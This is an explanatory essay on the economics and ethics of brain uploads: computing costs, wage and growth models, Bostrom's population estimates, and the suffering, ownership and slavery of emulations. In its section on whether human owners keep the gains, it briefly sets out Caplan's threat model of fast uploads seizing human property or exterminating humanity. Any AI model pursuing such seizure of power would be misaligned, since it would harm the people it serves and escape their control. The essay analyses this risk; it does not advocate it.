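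Speed helps here only because the estimate assumes that memory determines how many chips an upload needs. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. On today's GPUs, memory is the limit, so an upload can run somewhat faster without more chips. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, assumes instead that cost rises in proportion to speed, up to about ten million times human speed. An hour of work would then cost the same at any speed in that range, and running an upload faster would not bring it closer to breaking even.

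The table is also based on the owner paying only for working hours. If the upload has to run through its nights and weekends as well, 2,000 hours of work a year require 8,760 hours of computing, and the cost is 4.4 times as high. Hanson describes how an owner could avoid most of this extra cost by making a thousand copies of a plumber each morning and giving each copy a two-hour job. All but one of the copies then end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off, so he remembers a life of two-hour working days. The owner gets 2,000 hours of work a day for about 2,022 hours of computing.

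Shulman (2010) goes further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggesting that the owner could regularly save an emulation's state, find the moment at which it worked best, and start every short task from that state. Each copy would be rested and alert, and the owner would delete it when the task was done. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. If the gain were threefold, costs would need to fall by a factor of only 13 to 67. The method might even suit a frozen emulation, since a copy that lasts an hour has little need to form lasting memories. The method would also mean deleting enormous numbers of copies, and the formula includes no cost for that.

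If the price of the hardware halved every three years, which is only an assumption, a 40- to 200-fold fall would take 16 to 23 years. Memory has improved more slowly than processing, so progress in AI chips may be a poor guide. Sandberg built a statistical model of when emulation might arrive, in which the price of computing approaches a permanent floor by about 2040. If that floor were above the break-even cost, uploads would never pay for themselves as workers. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that the fall in price may slow but finds it very implausible that it would soon stop permanently, with artificial computing still far more expensive than brains.

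In the meantime, an owner could store the scan instead of running the upload at a loss. But the delay reduces its value. A 40-year career that begins 20 years from now is worth $5.1 million today, before running costs.

An upload that only breaks even produces no net value. If an hour of work cost $100 to run, half of the $9.2 million would go on computing. To keep 90% of it, the cost would have to be $20 an hour, which is 400 to 2,000 times below the present estimate. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson says uploads would quickly come to dominate the economy when renting one costs substantially less than a human subsistence wage. If that wage is $2 an hour, costs would have to fall by a factor of more than 4,000 to 20,000. At costs between these thresholds, uploads might be worth running as surgeons or engineers but not as cleaners.

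### Paying for the scan

The fixed cost F is too large for uploading a single worker to be profitable. Schons estimates that the first human emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars, and says the true figure could easily be ten times higher. If it costs $20 billion and each copy is worth $9.2 million, investors need about 2,200 copies working for 40 years to break even, even if computing is free. If computing takes half of what the copies earn, they need about 4,300. If only one attempt in five produces a usable worker, that number rises fivefold.

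Such an investment is conceivable because one scan can serve any number of copies. Training can be shared too, and Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for an em's job would have to cover the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies. An education too expensive to be worthwhile for one human might therefore be worthwhile for a million copies.

Investors would also compare the upload with other ways of getting the work done. Cannell (2023), in *The Economic Parity Challenge*, adds up the costs of scanning, imaging and running an emulation, and argues that the total must not exceed the cost of AGI. Such competition limits w in the formula, because a buyer won't pay $200 for an hour of work that they can get done equally well for $20.

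### Wages and social value

The example used a wage, or something close to it, for w. Robinson's *Philosophical Origins of the Economic Valuation of Life* says that expected earnings were the dominant way of valuing a life until the early 1970s. The method treats a worker's wage as a measure of what she contributes to the economy.

A worker's pay often differs from what the work is worth to society. A scientist's salary may be a tiny fraction of what a discovery is worth to everyone else, in which case V is far too low. V can also be too high. Suppose both sides in a lawsuit hire a hundred uploaded lawyers. The lawyers' output, measured by their fees, is enormous, but much of their work only cancels out the other side's, and the court may reach the same verdict it would have reached without them.

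The World Bank acknowledges that its figures are too low because they leave out benefits to other people, such as the benefits of living among educated neighbours. They also omit unpaid services at home, including childcare and cooking, which affects the figures for women most. The same method would count no output from an upload that spent its days comforting its widow or teaching its grandchildren.

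An investor can reasonably ignore an upload's benefits and harms to other people, because only the upload's wages will repay the loan. A government deciding whether to fund emulation should estimate those effects separately and take them into account.

### What the life is worth to its owner

Governments deciding whether to pay for safer roads usually use the value of a statistical life rather than a person's earnings. *The Value of Life* (Viscusi, 2005) bases this value on trade-offs between money and very small risks of death. Much of the evidence comes from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2022, *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*).

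Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $1,420 to take on an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death. Together they receive $14.2 million, and on average one of them dies. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current American value of a statistical life, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

It is also about 43 times the World Bank's figure for human capital per head in rich countries. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since they cover different populations and use prices from different years. But the gap is probably too wide for differences in method to explain all of it, so people seem to value being alive for much more than the wages it brings.

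The difference matters most for an upload that has stopped earning. When w is zero, each extra year of running the upload lowers V, so an owner who cared only about V would switch it off. If the upload is conscious and enjoys its life, the formula leaves out most of what the owner would be destroying. Hanson suggests that ems could instead retire at a thousandth of their working speed, which would be very cheap if cost were proportional to speed. But a slow upload would still need storage for its memories, which would limit the saving.

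Adding $14.2 million to V for each copy would be the wrong fix because it would count some benefits twice. People want to stay alive partly because they expect to earn and spend money. The figure also comes from humans, who have one body and no backup. An upload destroyed and then restored from a copy saved an hour earlier might see this as losing an hour or as dying and being replaced, depending on its view of identity. There are no labour market data yet on how much extra pay uploads would demand for this risk.

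### Multiplying an exceptional person

An upload could break even if the person's time were worth far more than $200 an hour. At present costs, the upload would have to produce between $8,000 and $40,000 an hour, or $16 million to $80 million in a working year. Some chief executives, fund managers and athletes earn that much. Hanson expects profit-seeking firms to scan the smartest and most conscientious people they can find, and to make vast numbers of copies of a few hundred of them.

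But much of a star's pay comes from her position. A company needs only one chief executive. If a fund manager's copies all spot the same bargain, their purchases raise the price until the bargain disappears. A physicist's copies may all arrive at the same theory, which is worth discovering only once. Hanson points out that a large family of copies would think too much alike to do well in creative trades, though he thinks standardised workers might have an advantage in contract law, where they could share a reputation.

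Suppose total output grows with the square root of the number of copies, so that 100 copies of a star produce ten times as much as one. Suppose also that the first copy's work is worth $8,000 an hour and the computing to run each copy costs $200 an hour. The owner gains from each added copy up to the 400th, and any further copy would cost more than it adds. The 400 copies produce $160,000 an hour and cost $80,000, for a profit of $80,000. Multiplying the first copy's profit of $7,800 by 400 gives $3.1 million, which is 39 times too high.

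The square root is only an illustration, and the right curve depends on the job. Tax returns can be prepared independently of one another, so output might grow almost in proportion to the number of copies until they ran out of clients. Managing a large organisation is harder to divide, and speed may be worth more than numbers there, although the formula treats ten copies and a tenfold increase in speed as equivalent. Hanson gives the example of a firm with 341 employees, whose top 21 managers spend most of their time in meetings. A single manager running 21 times as fast could replace them all and would have far fewer people to meet. A 21-fold speedup is about four times the highest speed that seems possible on GPUs.

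Emulations of the best people may not be available at first. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Such a model would not have any one person's career or reputation, so its builders could not estimate w from a particular person's earnings. They would have to put it to work and see what people would pay for its output.

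## How cheap copying would change wages and total output

An estimate that holds the wage at $200 an hour may be reasonable for a handful of uploads, but not for millions, because cheap copying would change the wage itself. Hanson explained why in 1994, using the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist:

1. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living.
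2. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, nobody has to give the copy any money. It can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.
3. She keeps agreeing to copies until competition among them brings the wage down to her minimum.
4. Other uploaded lawyers may refuse to copy themselves, but that doesn't protect their pay. A few willing lawyers are enough, as long as they don't collude.
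5. Copies borrow to train for other trades, wherever the wage still exceeds the cost of running and training them.

Wages in each trade would therefore fall towards the cost of running a copy, plus the smallest extra payment that any upload would accept. There would be more contract lawyers than ever, for example, but many of the original ones would have lost their work to copies.

Wages might not fall at once. In Hanson's 1998 formal model, from *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages rise while machines do only a few jobs, because the machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Wages fall once machines do most jobs, unless customers will pay extra for services that only a human can provide.

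### A small example

Suppose 1,000 workers each earn $60 an hour, using a fixed stock of land, factories and machines. Together they produce $100,000 of goods an hour, of which workers receive 60% and the owners of the capital 40%. In the standard textbook model, output is then proportional to L^0.6, where L is the number of workers, and the wage equals what one more worker would add to output. Now suppose uploads arrive that do the same work and cost $10 an hour to run.

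| Per hour | No uploads | 9,000 uploads | 87,200 uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | $100,000 | $398,000 | $1,470,000 |
| Wage | $60 | $24 | $10 |
| Income of capital owners | $40,000 | $159,000 | $588,000 |
| Cost of running the uploads | $0 | $90,000 | $872,000 |

Copying stops at about 87,200 uploads, because the next one would earn less than it costs. By then, output has risen almost 15-fold and the wage has fallen by five-sixths. The net gain, which is the extra output minus the cost of running the uploads, is about $500,000 an hour. Multiplying the number of copies by the old wage minus the running cost per copy would overstate this gain at $4.4 million an hour.

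The uploads get none of this gain. Each earns exactly what it costs to run, so its worth under the formula for lifetime value would be about zero. The human workers together lose $50,000 an hour, and the owners of capital gain $548,000. The income of a worker who owns a thousandth of the capital rises from $100 to $598 an hour, but the income of a worker who owns none falls from $60 to $10.

More factories would make each worker more productive, but they wouldn't keep the wage up for long, because once it rose above $10 an hour, someone would profit from making more copies. This depends on the assumed cost of $10 an hour to run a copy. At the $20,000 to $80,000 an hour estimated for present hardware, copying wouldn't start.

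Economists have since applied similar reasoning to AGI. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks new technology could keep wages up for years, but sees a one-in-three chance that within 20 years they fall below what a human needs to live on. In Restrepo's model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), wages settle at the value of the computing needed to replace a worker. They end up higher on average than before AGI, but labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

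The models differ in what can become scarce. Restrepo's basic model has only labour and computing as inputs, so a shortage of land or factories never reduces the value of a unit of computing. Barnett's model includes scarce land. In Hanson's model, computers keep getting cheaper, which lowers wages.

### How fast the economy might grow

The world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson uses a doubling time of one month and expects the whole era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it. He gives two main arguments for such fast growth.

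Factories could reproduce themselves quickly if they didn't have to wait for skilled workers to grow up. *The Age of Em*, as quoted on Econlib, gives the example of a 3D printer that can make about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in five weeks. According to Slate Star Codex's review, the book also estimates that machine shops and factories need one to three months to produce machines equivalent to their own.

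The other argument is historical. Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that growth rates have jumped more than fifty-fold twice, first with farming and then with industry. Another fifty-fold jump would cut the doubling time only to about three and a half months, and reaching one month would take a 180-fold jump. Hanson was less specific in a later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, saying the economy may double "every few months or faster".

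The 1998 model gives much slower growth. Once machines can do any human job, the steady growth rate is

g = (a + s × d) / (1 − k − s)

- **a** is the yearly improvement in general technology, 1%.
- **d** is the rate at which computer prices fall. Halving every two years corresponds to about 35% a year.
- **s** is the combined weight of labour and computers in production, 0.27.
- **k** is the weight of all other capital, 0.5.

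In the model, output grows 45% a year, doubling every 18 months, compared with growth of 4.3% a year without such machines. In one version where some jobs remain exclusively human, output doubles every 27 months.

Nearly all the acceleration comes from d. If computer prices halved only every ten years, the same formula would give growth of about 12% a year. If prices stopped falling, as in Sandberg's model of a cost floor, growth would settle at about 4% a year. Output would still rise while copies filled the available jobs, but it wouldn't keep growing unusually fast afterwards.

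The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague and frequent critic, calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". His Econlib review lists obstacles such as zoning, scarce natural resources and any essential task that still needs a human. He says he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the yearly growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world.

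The reply is a good reason not to rule out a large acceleration, but we can't tell from two past jumps how large the next would be. A printer's copying time also leaves out the mines, power stations and permits that a whole economy needs.

Faster growth also would not mean that people became richer at the same rate. In a comment on Caplan's review, Hanson says most of the em economy's output is what ems need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling. In the example above, running the uploads takes 59% of output.

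### Whether human owners would keep the gains

Hanson thinks nearly everyone could gain from uploads, because total wealth would rise even as wages fell. He would rather tax uploads and compensate the losers than ban copying. But his example of how most people could get richer assumes they hold similar mixes of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads. People who own little besides their ability to work would depend on the compensation. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect inequality to keep rising under full automation and see no obvious solution.

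Uploads might also seize what humans own. Hanson argues that groups who share laws, markets and friends rarely revolt, so uploads should live and work among ordinary people. Caplan objects that fast uploads would have many more chances to change their minds. If each generation of uploads had a 0.5% chance of taking everything, and 100 generations passed in a calendar year, the yearly risk would be about 40%. After they debated the book, Hanson clarified on Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of uploads exterminating humanity within a year at no more than 30%.

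Caplan's figure depends on uploads running thousands of times faster than people. At five times human speed, roughly the limit on present GPUs, about a fifth of a generation would pass in a year. The same risk per generation would then give a yearly risk of 0.1%.

### Who would supply the copies

If everyone's upload costs the same to run, an employer who needs a contract lawyer has little reason to choose anyone but the best. Hanson thought that if scanning were expensive compared with copying, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. Early uploads would have more experience and a proven record. He also argued that delaying uploading would make this inequality worse, because cheaper hardware would let the first uploads multiply and run faster.

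Competition would select for attitudes as well as ability. Lenders would prefer capable people willing to work for very little who valued life even when it was hard or short, because their copies would be the most likely to repay. Many copies would also have to accept being shut down when a task ended or their money ran out. Hanson expects successful uploads to regard this as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. Uploads who copied themselves just because they liked company would multiply at first, then lose out to those who invested more carefully.

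For most people, a good salary today is a poor guide to what an employer would pay for their upload. The main exception is work that benefits from different ways of thinking.

### Karnofsky's digital people

Holden Karnofsky makes a broader case in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. His "digital people" include uploads and any other software minds that should be seen as humanity's descendants. He finds *The Age of Em* too specific and doesn't expect the future to resemble the world it describes. But he agrees that copying and adjustable speed could make growth explosive. For example, a digital person could try hundreds of approaches to a problem in parallel, then copy whichever version succeeded.

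He also expects a revolution in social science. It is hard to tell now whether meditation helps people, because those who meditate differ from those who don't in many other ways. A digital person could have a copy meditate for several years and then compare the copy's life with their own.

This would be a much cleaner comparison, but researchers would need several copies in each group, because two copies might come to differ for reasons unrelated to meditation. Running that many would be very expensive on present hardware. Such experiments could also become abusive if copies had no right to refuse.

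Karnofsky's other main point is that whoever ran digital people's server could have almost unlimited power over them. Digital people could live without hunger, disease or physical violence, because a virtual world need not transmit the sensation of a punch. But a dictator could program that world to return to an earlier state, including its inhabitants' minds, whenever a change of leader seemed likely. A better government could use the same method to protect basic rights permanently. Unlike the growth forecasts, this concern about control doesn't depend on uploads being fast or numerous, so it would apply even to the first person uploaded.

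### Whether the copies would be slaves

Caplan (2016) expects most ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argues that the law wouldn't protect ems, because people feel little sympathy for non-humans, and that owners could choose docile minds to copy. Free workers can hide how much they can do, but an owner of ems could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved, and threaten the rest with pain if they did less. Caplan considers this a great outcome for humans, because he doesn't think ems would be conscious.

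In his reply, Hanson says that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical work. He argues that employers who want creativity or initiative mostly rely on other motives, and that the best guide to how ems would work is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who don't work under threat of torture. Caplan's counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they were slow to build a bomb. In Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend resources on frightening them.

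How much of *The Age of Em* is right depends heavily on this dispute. Caplan initially said that at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if he was right about slavery. He lowered his estimate to 80% after checking five random pages. Hanson went through the same checks in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, and put the figure at 63%, or 31% without the objections that assumed "robot-like" ems.

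Hanson also appeals to history in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, saying that slaves were usually a minority even in societies that had many of them. Hansen (2016) objects in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that parts of this quick historical review are wrong.

A better argument against Caplan is that slavery would save owners little when wages are already near the cost of hardware. In the example, a free upload earns $10 an hour, and a slave would cost $10 an hour to run. An owner would gain only by getting more work out of the slave, but fear might reduce the quality of that work. Hanson thinks debt would give investors most of what they want without this problem.

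Hanson also points out that the first uploads would be volunteers who didn't expect to become slaves. But their consent offers limited protection. Copies can be stolen, and he concedes that if the law allowed slavery, one productive slave could be copied to fill every job where doing so was profitable. The legal status of copies would therefore matter more than the number of volunteers. It might have little effect on total output, but if uploads are conscious, it would greatly affect their quality of life.

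### Whether the copies would stay human

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex review, worries that employers would edit their workers' minds. Drugs can already sharpen concentration or suppress sexual desire. In an upload, programmers could apply such effects to one part of the brain, test them on thousands of copies, and restore a backup if something went wrong. An employer might control a worker's reward centre so that she wanted to think only about the task. Alexander fears that competition would eventually produce an economy that grew without benefiting anyone recognisably human.

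In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that much of what Alexander expects employers to remove is useful. He says breaks make people more productive, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and friendship help people work together. He also finds it odd to see little value in minds devoted to work, since many of the people we most admire are workaholics.

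This is persuasive for a manager or scientist who has to work well for years, but less so for a copy that exists for an afternoon, which has little use for friendships and won't live to suffer a drug's long-term effects. Hanson expects many copies to be short-lived, so his forecast makes this kind of editing more tempting, and he offers no assurance about the long term.

### If other AI takes the work first

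Alexander also doubts that uploads would arrive before AI could do the work. Engineers built aeroplanes without copying birds in detail, and he expects them to build intelligent machines before they can copy a brain. According to his review, Hanson expected uploads in about a century and human-level AI in at least 400 years, basing the AI estimate on informal conversations with AI researchers. Progress in AI since 2016 has made that estimate very hard to defend.

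Hanson replies that he claims more expertise on what would happen if cheap ems came first than on how likely that is. His argument about wages doesn't require uploads. When he announced his growth model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), he described it as covering "uploads or AIs". But by the same reasoning, cheaper AI would undercut uploads. In the example, AI that did the work for $1 an hour would lower the wage to $1, too little to cover an upload's running costs.

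## Counting the value in lives rather than money

Economic output is a poor measure of how good a life is, so donors and moral philosophers often count lives instead. They count people alive today who might escape death, and a far larger number of people who don't exist yet but might one day live on computers.

### Lives saved by preserving brains

Donors can't yet pay to upload anyone, but they can pay to preserve a brain in the hope that someone will upload it later. The cheapest way is to remove the brain after death, soak it in fixative and keep it in preservative on a shelf. In the United States this costs about $1,000, plus perhaps $300 for long-term storage. Advocates add $200 for the eventual revival, which makes $1,500, and divide the total by the chance that revival works:

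| Chance of revival | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| 75% | $2,000 |
| 50% | $3,000 |
| 10% | $15,000 |
| 1% | $150,000 |
| 0.01% | $15 million |

At 50%, preservation would be about as cost-effective as antimalarial medicine, which the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates saves a life for around $3,000.

The true chance is probably well below 50%. The physicians gave a median of 25.5%, which would make the cost about $5,900 per life saved, but they were judging preservation under the right conditions. A brain that goes into fixative hours after an ordinary death has already begun to break down, and the fixative takes a long time to reach the middle. Nectome's procedure should preserve more, but at its list price of $250,000 and the same 25.5% chance, each life saved would cost nearly $1 million.

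The allowance of $200 for revival is even harder to defend. Invested at 3% above inflation, $200 grows to about $3,800 in a century and takes roughly 600 years to reach $10 billion. Schons expects even later human scans to cost more than that, and the allowance also has to cover running the upload. If scanning, modelling and running one person cost $1 million in today's money, each life saved would cost more than that, however likely revival was. In effect, the $1,500 buys a chance of revival, and somebody else will have to fund the revival itself.

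The comparison with malaria also treats all lives saved as equal. Antimalarial medicine mostly saves young children, whereas most people whose brains are preserved will have died old. Some philosophers think a complete life lasts about 60 years and that further years matter less. On the other hand, an upload might live for centuries.

### Lives that could exist on computers

The numbers become far larger once future people count. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, who later co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by letting starlight go to waste:

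1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars.
2. A planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second.
3. Simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations per second.
4. The stars could therefore support 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives.
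5. A century lasts about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay costs about 3 × 10^28 lives, which Bostrom gives as 10^29.

The second step requires much better hardware. The Sun emits about 4 × 10^26 watts, so the computer would have to perform about 2.6 × 10^15 operations per joule. An H100 drawing 700 watts performs about 10^11 per joule, roughly 26,000 times fewer.

The third step is at the low end of the estimates for emulation. The table repeats the calculation with more demanding models, treating one operation as one FLOP:

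| Computation per mind | Minds at once | Lives lost per second of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s (Bostrom, 2003) | 10^38 | 3 × 10^28 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^37 | 3 × 10^27 |
| 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s (five compartments, every synapse updated at each step) | 7 × 10^35 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 10^30 FLOP/s (modelling how protein complexes are distributed, from the 2008 roadmap) | 10^25 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Biological people, 10 billion per star | 10^23 | 3 × 10^13 |

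The answer falls by 13 orders of magnitude between the first row and the fourth, yet emulations would still outnumber biological people a hundred to one. This assumes that computers can get enough memory, which the calculation ignores, and that a model need not simulate individual molecules. Simulating them would take 10^43 FLOP/s by the roadmap's estimate, which would leave room for only about 10^12 minds, far fewer than the number of biological people.

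In 2014 Bostrom published two larger figures, this time for the whole future of the reachable universe: at least 10^35 biological lives, or 10^58 if digital people are possible. For the biological figure, he assumed that a tenth of the stars have a planet that could hold a billion people for a billion years. For the digital figure, he assumed that computers could perform 10^85 operations in total and that a century-long emulated life takes about 10^27, which is 10^18 per second. If an emulation needed 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second instead, the total would fall to about 10^57.

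The 10^23-fold gap between the biological and digital figures partly reflects different assumptions about resource use, so it doesn't measure how much more efficient digital life is. The biological figure is based on a scenario in which most starlight goes unused, and Bostrom thought artificial space habitats could raise it to around 10^43. The digital figure is based on computers near the physical limits of efficiency.

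These are also estimates of how many people could exist. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) instead estimates how many to expect, allowing for the chance that humanity dies out early or never leaves Earth. The result is about 10^30. If humanity stays on Earth, a steady 11 billion lives per century for a million years would total about 100 trillion.

Newberry estimates that 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth could support 140 trillion digital people at a time, assuming each needs about 12 watts, roughly as much as a brain. An emulation running on 20,000 H100s, the middle estimate, would draw 14 million watts, excluding cooling. With chips like those, the same sunlight would power about 120 million emulations, far fewer than the number of people alive today.

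To show that the total is robust, Newberry imagines a sceptic who gives humanity a one-in-10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going farther, and who expects a trillionth of all resources to go to digital people. Newberry reports that this sceptic should still expect 10^28 lives. But these inputs give about 10^23, since a settled Solar System would hold 10^27 biological lives and digital people would add only a thousandth to that. Even 10^23 is a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived, but nearly all of those lives would be biological, so someone can expect an enormous future without expecting any uploads.

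Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years, so these numbers don't show that humanity should hurry to build uploads. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

### Whether such large numbers should guide anyone

The philosopher Jan Narveson held that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On this view, the 10^58 possible people have no claim to exist, so we do not wrong them by choosing not to settle space. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, reply that a strict version of the view would give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, because our actions now change which people are later born. A more moderate version could give extra weight to existing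 people without ignoring everyone else.

On an asymmetric version, we have no duty to create happy people but a strong duty not to create miserable ones. Anyone who accepts it should care a great deal about digital minds, mainly because they might be miserable.

Even someone who cares only about people alive today might have to take the far future seriously, because uploading could let some of them live to see it. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, examine how much such a life would be worth to the person who starts it. Suppose an upload keeps a share w of its psychology from one year to the next, and its present self cares about each later self in proportion to what remains. An endless life is then worth only w / (1 − w) ordinary years:

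- If w is 99%, an endless life is worth 99 years.
- If w is 99.9%, it is worth 999 years.

Gustafsson and Kosonen think an upload would have good reason to forget old memories to make room for new ones, so a long life alone might not have astronomical value, but copies could. They compare one upload that lives for four good years with two uploads of the same person that live for three each. The two copies are worth six years to the original if she should add up the value of both lives, but only three if she should treat copying as a lottery over which one she becomes, in which case the single upload is better. They favour adding, which would make a large number of copies extremely valuable to the person copied. But everyone else would have the same reason to copy themselves, and they would all compete for the same computers.

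Counting copies as lives is also difficult because their lifespans could vary widely. Bostrom's totals assume lives of a hundred years, but Hanson expects many copies to last an afternoon. If each lasted around four hours, a billion such copies would together have about as much experience as 700,000 people who are awake 16 hours a day have in a year. Shulman and Bostrom add that a mind with a long potential lifespan may suffer a serious loss if its owner erases it to make room for a newer model. If death is bad in itself, dividing the same amount of experience among more short lives is worse because it means more deaths.

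Large totals can also overwhelm ordinary judgement. Suppose a fundraiser says that a donation has a one-in-10^20 chance of securing a future with 10^30 lives. The expected gain is 10^10 lives, more than the number of people now alive. But nobody can tell a chance of one in 10^20 from one in 10^25, or be sure that the donation won't slightly reduce the chance of a good future. Newberry would answer that the relevant chances are much larger. For instance, settling the Milky Way would allow about 10^35 biological lives, so even a one-in-100,000 chance of it gives an expected 10^30 lives. This supports the claim that the future may be very large, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a particular uploading project would improve it.

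The doomsday argument is a more technical objection. If the future holds 10^30 people, those alive today are among the very first, which seems unlikely, so perhaps the future is much smaller. Newberry replies that this reasoning is highly contentious. On one rival principle, a person is more likely to exist if there are more people in total, which exactly cancels out the improbability of being among the first.

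The digital totals also assume that emulations would be conscious. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected number of digital lives falls only by a factor of ten, for example from 10^58 to 10^57. The bigger danger is that a civilisation might replace its biological people with uploads it wrongly believed were conscious. It would then have given up perhaps 10^35 biological lives without creating any conscious digital ones. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue similarly about individuals that, if well-being consists of experiences, an unconscious upload would be worthless to the person who uploaded.

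### Suffering in early emulations and emulated animals

Whatever multiplies good lives also multiplies bad ones. If one miserable life cancels out ten good ones, the total is negative whenever more than one life in 11 is miserable, and adding more lives in the same proportions lowers it further.

Evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the greatest pleasures because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers might correct this imbalance in minds they design from scratch, but a faithful upload would inherit it.

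Researchers will emulate animals before they emulate people, so the first emulations to suffer, if any do, will probably be animals. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. As BioEdge quotes it, researchers should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original, and treat it accordingly. A laboratory would then need as good a reason to hurt an emulated mouse as to hurt a real one. Sandberg also argues, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse as pinching a real mouse's, an argument that doesn't depend on what the emulation feels.

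The rule is sensible because one mistake is much worse than the other. Sparing an unconscious program from painful experiments slows some research, but wrongly assuming that a conscious program feels nothing could mean torturing it thousands of times, since software is easy to restart. Emulations might eventually replace many laboratory animals, but Sandberg notes in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* that developing an accurate virtual animal will probably require experiments on real ones.

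The question has already come up for a virtual fly. Eon Systems (2026), which made it, said that nobody knows what the fly experiences and that the company wanted to give it "a rich environment, not just a test box". *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* disputes that the company had uploaded a fly. The brain model leaves out so much that the case for thinking the virtual fly can suffer is weak. Still, Sandberg's rule would be easy to follow here, because it requires no more care than people owe a real fly.

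An early human emulation could be much worse off. Errors in the model might cause pain, panic or confusion that it might be unable to report. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical emulation called Emma, whose developers train her for a task. They could watch for brain states that indicate pain in humans, but much of her training would put her in states no human brain has been in, and neuroscientists might not be able to interpret them. Disabling her pain centre might prevent some suffering but would probably impair the rest of her mind. The developers would also have a commercial reason to stop her from appearing to suffer, whether or not this reduced her suffering.

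The philosopher Thomas Metzinger warns of a "suffering explosion" and has called for an outright ban on research into artificial consciousness (*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, 2025). The danger is real, but a ban would be hard to apply to emulation, because much of the work is ordinary neuroscience and nobody can say at what point a brain model becomes complex enough to be covered. A narrower rule could require developers to pause a human-scale model at the first sign of distress and keep its saved state until they understood what was wrong. Sandberg says he doesn't want people "to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses" (*Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, Inverse).

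### Copying, ownership and forced work

An accurate upload that feels well would still be at the mercy of whoever controls the computer. Sandberg, quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), says anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation, or copy it without anyone noticing. Some people who preserve brains for a living share this worry. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) points out that the danger should worry people more if they believe the upload would really be them.

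Chomanski compares an adult upload's dependence to a small child's, except that the upload's might never end, and asks whether it is wrong to create someone so vulnerable. In his thought experiment, a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a healthy child, but also puts a device in the child's head that lets one man change her personality or kill her at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks accepting would be fine if everyone always acted justly, but clearly wrong in a world of sadists. Since real people fall somewhere in between, he concludes that the answer depends mostly on institutions.

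He favours competing institutions over a single central authority. He argues that a person is less vulnerable when several independent providers can supply what she needs, so an upload would be safer if it could move to another host. But the first host could secretly keep a copy, which would remember deciding to leave and would still be held there after the other upload had gone free.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest several protections:

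- Nobody should make a digital mind work without its informed consent, if it is capable of giving it.
- The law should treat the theft of a digital mind as something like kidnapping, and not merely as software piracy.
- Inspectors should be able to look inside private computers for mistreated minds, much as child protection services can enter a home. The inspector could itself be a digital mind that reports any crime and then forgets everything else it saw.
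- Regulators should stop firms from creating minds that are unlikely to have good lives.

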